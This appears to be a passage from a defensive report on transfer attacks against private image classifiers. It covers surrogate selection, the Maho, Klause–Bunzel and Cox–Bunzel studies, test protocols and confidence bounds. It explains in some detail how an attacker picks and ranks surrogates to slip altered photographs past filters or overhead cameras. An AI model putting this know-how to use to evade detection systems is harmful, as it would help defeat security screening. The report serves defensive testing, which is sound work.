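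The gain from ranking was modest when the attacker had to use one fixed picture and could only choose among perturbations of it. This fits the MNIST result, in which nearly all perturbations of the same digit had the same success. Ranking is therefore of little use to the traveller at the airport, who has only one face, but very useful to someone who wants to get any one of 500 photographs past a filter.

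The choice of surrogate also matters. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) compared 48 ImageNet models as both surrogates and targets, never pairing a target with a surrogate of the same architecture, and measured how large a change each attack needed. On their scale, 1 means a transfer attack does as well as a white-box attack, 0 means it does as well as a query attack with 2,000 queries, and a negative score means it does worse than the query attack. The table gives the scores for the attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture.

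| How the attacker picks one surrogate | Queries to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 |
| By how closely its answers match the target's on 200 ordinary pictures | 200 | 0.18 |
| For each picture, by how well the attack works on her other models | 0 | 0.38 |
| Both of these criteria combined | 200 | 0.40 |
| The best surrogate for each picture, known in advance | not applicable | 0.52 |

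An attacker who picks a public model at random does badly, but one who chooses it by testing attacks on her other public models does nearly as well as one who can also query the target. Refusing queries would therefore do little to protect an agency against this kind of selection. The scores overstate the attacker's success in one respect, because Maho and colleagues assume that she knows exactly how much to alter each picture. In practice she would need a few queries to find out, or would have to alter the picture more than necessary.

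### Attackers who can fail cheaply

How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what failure costs her. Suppose a success is worth G to her, a failure costs C, and the attack has probability p of working. On average it pays if

p > C / (C + G)

The traveller would need more than an 80% chance of getting through if arrest were four times as bad as getting through is good, and more than 99% if it were 99 times as bad. If someone puts a printed pattern on a lorry's roof and the attack fails, the lorry may be about as visible as before. If failure is a tenth as bad for her as success is good, a chance of about 9% is enough. She also risks revealing her method, but only if somebody notices the pattern and understands its purpose.

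Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten give a 57% chance of at least one success, and 30 give 92%. Judging by the MNIST results, ten perturbations of the same picture are far from independent, so the attacker would do better with ten different pictures or surrogates. Against the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues, sending copies made with many surrogates succeeded several times as often as sending a single copy.

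Sitawarin and colleagues, who proposed the PubDef defence, expect a cautious attacker to use transfer attacks, while Katzir and Elovici expect the same attacker to give up. Sitawarin and colleagues give authentication and malware detection as tasks where a failed attack exposes the attacker at once. Query attacks need many failures, so they conclude that transfer from public models is the attack to prepare for, and they expect it to become the most common kind against security-sensitive systems. The two views differ over whether the attacker has a better option than transfer. A spy with a stolen password probably does, but a unit trying to hide vehicles from an overhead camera may have only paint, nets and patches.

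An agency can therefore use this argument to lower its estimate of how often certain people will attack, but not its estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

### Similarity between networks as a predictor

If a measurable similarity between two networks predicted whether attacks transfer between them, the owner of a private model could compare it with public models and avoid running most of the test attacks. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (January 2025), Klause and Bunzel tested this idea on 20 public convolutional networks.

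Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same n pictures through both networks and, for a chosen layer in each, records how similarly the layer responds to every pair of pictures. This gives a table with n rows and n columns for each layer. CKA compares the tables K and L:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two tables vary together. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because both tables have n rows and n columns, the layers can differ in size. Klause and Bunzel computed the score for every pair of layers and averaged the results to get one score for each pair of networks. They also tried a version that averages only layers at similar depths.

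The average CKA scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57, and had no consistent correlation with transfer across 14 versions of common attacks. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the transfer success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. The table shows how often its predictions were within one percentage point of the measured rate.

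| Attacks | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 96% | 74% |
| Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for a very small change | 91% | 71% |
| PGD and the fast gradient sign method | 4% | 1% |
| All attacks together | 8% | 4% |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 90%, but this is true only of the targeted attacks in the first two rows. On all attacks together, the tree did worse than always predicting the average. "Black-box" here means that the attacker queries the surrogate without using its gradients. An outsider who has downloaded the surrogate has no reason to avoid using them, and would more likely use PGD or something stronger, for which the predictions were poor.

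The good results may not carry over to a new model either. The black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with little variation between networks, so their success rates were easy to guess fairly well. The tree's inputs also included each network's number of layers, which nearly identifies the network. Klause and Bunzel set aside a random fifth of the results for testing, so the tree had probably been trained on other pairs that included each test network and could have learned how easily that network was fooled. It would have no such results for a private model outside the 20.

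Some of the underlying figures are also odd. Targeted PGD examples transferred 75% of the time and untargeted ones 46%, though other studies found that untargeted examples transfer more often. Several attacks had higher success rates after transfer than the 87% average on the networks they were made for. Until another team repeats the measurements, an owner shouldn't treat a low similarity score as evidence of safety.

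### A proposal for quantifying the risk

In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel built on this work in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. The paper argues that no owner can test every attack from every possible surrogate, and proposes testing a sample chosen by similarity. The owner computes the CKA score between its own model and each candidate surrogate, then picks at least one with a high score and at least one with a low score. The paper suggests thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, and using five or more surrogates for better coverage. The owner attacks its model from each chosen surrogate, then uses regression to fit success rate to similarity and estimate the risk from other surrogates.

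The proposal includes low-score surrogates because attacks built on different surrogates may exploit different weaknesses, while attacks built on ten surrogates similar to the target might all exploit the same one. It also relies on access that only the owner has, since computing CKA requires the private model's internal responses.

Cox and Bunzel report no experiment, so nobody knows whether this sample predicts risk better than a random one. The regression relies on a link between similarity and transfer that the earlier study found only for some attacks. The thresholds may also be impractical. Among the 20 public networks, a score of 0.55 was two standard deviations above the average, so few pairs reached it. An agency with an unusual radar classifier might find no public model that scores that high. The method also saves less work than it first appears to, because the owner would still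 have to collect candidate surrogates, choose pictures for the comparison and run the attacks.

Trying attacks out directly seems to work better. In the comparison by Maho and colleagues, it was a better way to pick a surrogate than resemblance to the target. The target's owner can go further and run every attack on the target itself.

### A test the owner can run

The agency should first list what an outsider could learn about its model from contracts, press releases, job advertisements and published research. The list determines which surrogates to build or download. Each row below adds surrogates for an outsider who knows more.

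| What the outsider might have | Surrogates to include |
|---|---|
| A general idea of the task | Public models for similar tasks, and models that the testers train on pictures and labels they collect themselves |
| Knowledge of the type of sensor or scene | Models trained on public data of that type, such as xView or MSTAR |
| The architecture | Models of the same design trained on public data |
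| The name of the public base model | The base itself, and copies fine-tuned on public data |
| An account on the system | A surrogate trained on the private model's answers |
| Stolen parameters | The private model itself, in a white-box attack |

The first four rows describe transfer attacks. The last two are for comparison and show how much the agency would lose if secrecy failed. Concurrent Technologies Corp. and the Robotics Research Center at the US Military Academy, West Point, are developing a tool that applies to the row about accounts, according to ExecutiveBiz. It will use a model-stealing pipeline, software that copies a model through access to it, to find out which architectures and training methods are most vulnerable.

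*SW-ProxyCE* and *TransferBreaker* show why the agency should cover several rows. *SW-ProxyCE* defines the transfer risk of a public base model as how much damage adversarial examples made on it do to the private model, which the owner can measure directly. *TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a defence for fine-tuned speech-recognition models and tests it against increasingly well-informed attackers. When the attacker had only the public base, the defended model got 27.8% of words wrong on average, compared with 42.8% for a model with standard adversarial training. When the attacker knew the defence and trained a surrogate on public speech recordings, the defended model got 43.1% wrong and the other model 45.0%. Testing with the base alone would have shown a 15-point advantage, but the advantage was only about two points against the better surrogate.

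Every row needs both ordinary and defended surrogates, since attacks built on defended models transfer far better to defended targets. The agency should include several defended models, because Fenaux and colleagues showed that the most robust one is not reliably the best surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi found that surrogates that had stopped training early produced stronger attacks than a fully trained copy of the private model, so testing with such a copy doesn't show the worst case. They call estimates based on it highly misleading. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that use several surrogates at once, also concludes that earlier evaluations were too optimistic about the choice of surrogates and about robust targets.

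The team that makes the adversarial examples should not see the private model's answers until it has finished, though it can tune its attacks on surrogate models, as an outsider would. A separate team then runs the examples through the private model, along with clean pictures and pictures with random noise of equal size. Repeating the test at several perturbation budgets helps. Maho and colleagues point out that a robust surrogate can look excellent at one generous budget because fooling it takes a large change, which would fool any weaker model too. Where the outsider would not know the agency's labels, the testers can use the masked attack of Richards and colleagues, whose result serves as a lower bound.

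The agency should then report the mean success rate across the surrogates alongside the highest. Suppose attacks made with each of 19 surrogates fool the model on 5% of photographs, and attacks made with one other surrogate fool it on 60%. The mean, about 8%, estimates the success rate of an attacker who picks a surrogate at random. If the surrogate with the 60% rate is a popular public base model, 60% is the better forecast. An agency that expects an attacker to send many copies should also report the share of photographs on which an attack from at least one surrogate succeeded.

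The worst result among the surrogates is partly luck. If the attack's true success rate were 10% against each of 20 surrogates, the highest rate measured on 100 photographs would typically be about 16%. The testers can correct for this by using half of the photographs to find the worst surrogate and the other half to measure the attack's success rate against it.

An overall rate is also accurate only if the attacker sends pictures at random, and she would probably send the most promising ones. Levy and colleagues propose measuring transferability at k, the success rate of the k examples that rank highest on the attacker's own models. An agency could calculate it for k = 1, 10 and 100. It should also report results for each class separately, because the average success rate can be low even if the model nearly always misses an altered missile launcher.

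### What 20 failures prove

Suppose the testers alter one photograph using 20 surrogates and the private model labels every version correctly. The true success rate p, meaning the share of all such surrogates that would fool the model on this photograph, could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that 20 independent surrogates all fail is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

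(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

None of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 13.9%. If one had succeeded, the bound would be 21.6%. Adding more surrogates tightens the bound slowly.

| Independent surrogates, all failing | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

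With the five surrogates that Cox and Bunzel suggest, a clean result on one photograph leaves open a success rate of almost half.

Testing more photographs gives a better estimate of the average risk, though it does not lower the bound for any one photograph. The testers can hold back each surrogate in turn and count how often it succeeds on photographs where the other 19 all failed. If, for example, a held-back surrogate succeeds on 14 of 700 such photographs, the average remaining risk from a further surrogate of the same kind is about 2%, well below the bound of 13.9%.

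The calculation assumes the surrogates are independent, and public models often aren't. If the 20 surrogates are four groups of five near-identical models, perhaps because each group shares a base model, the testers have only four independent results, and the bound rises to 52.7%. Counting groups of related models is therefore safer than counting individual models.

All of these figures also assume that real attackers' surrogates resemble the ones in the test. Testing with public photograph classifiers, however many, cannot bound the risk from an opponent who has images from the same kind of radar as the agency. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who combines surrogates, unless the testers do so too. Maho and colleagues found that three well-chosen surrogates together scored 0.56 against one target, compared with 0.47 for 20 random ones, so the testers should include a few well-chosen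 combinations. Even if the private model has not changed, the agency has to repeat the test when new public models or attack methods appear, because an outsider can adopt them at once.
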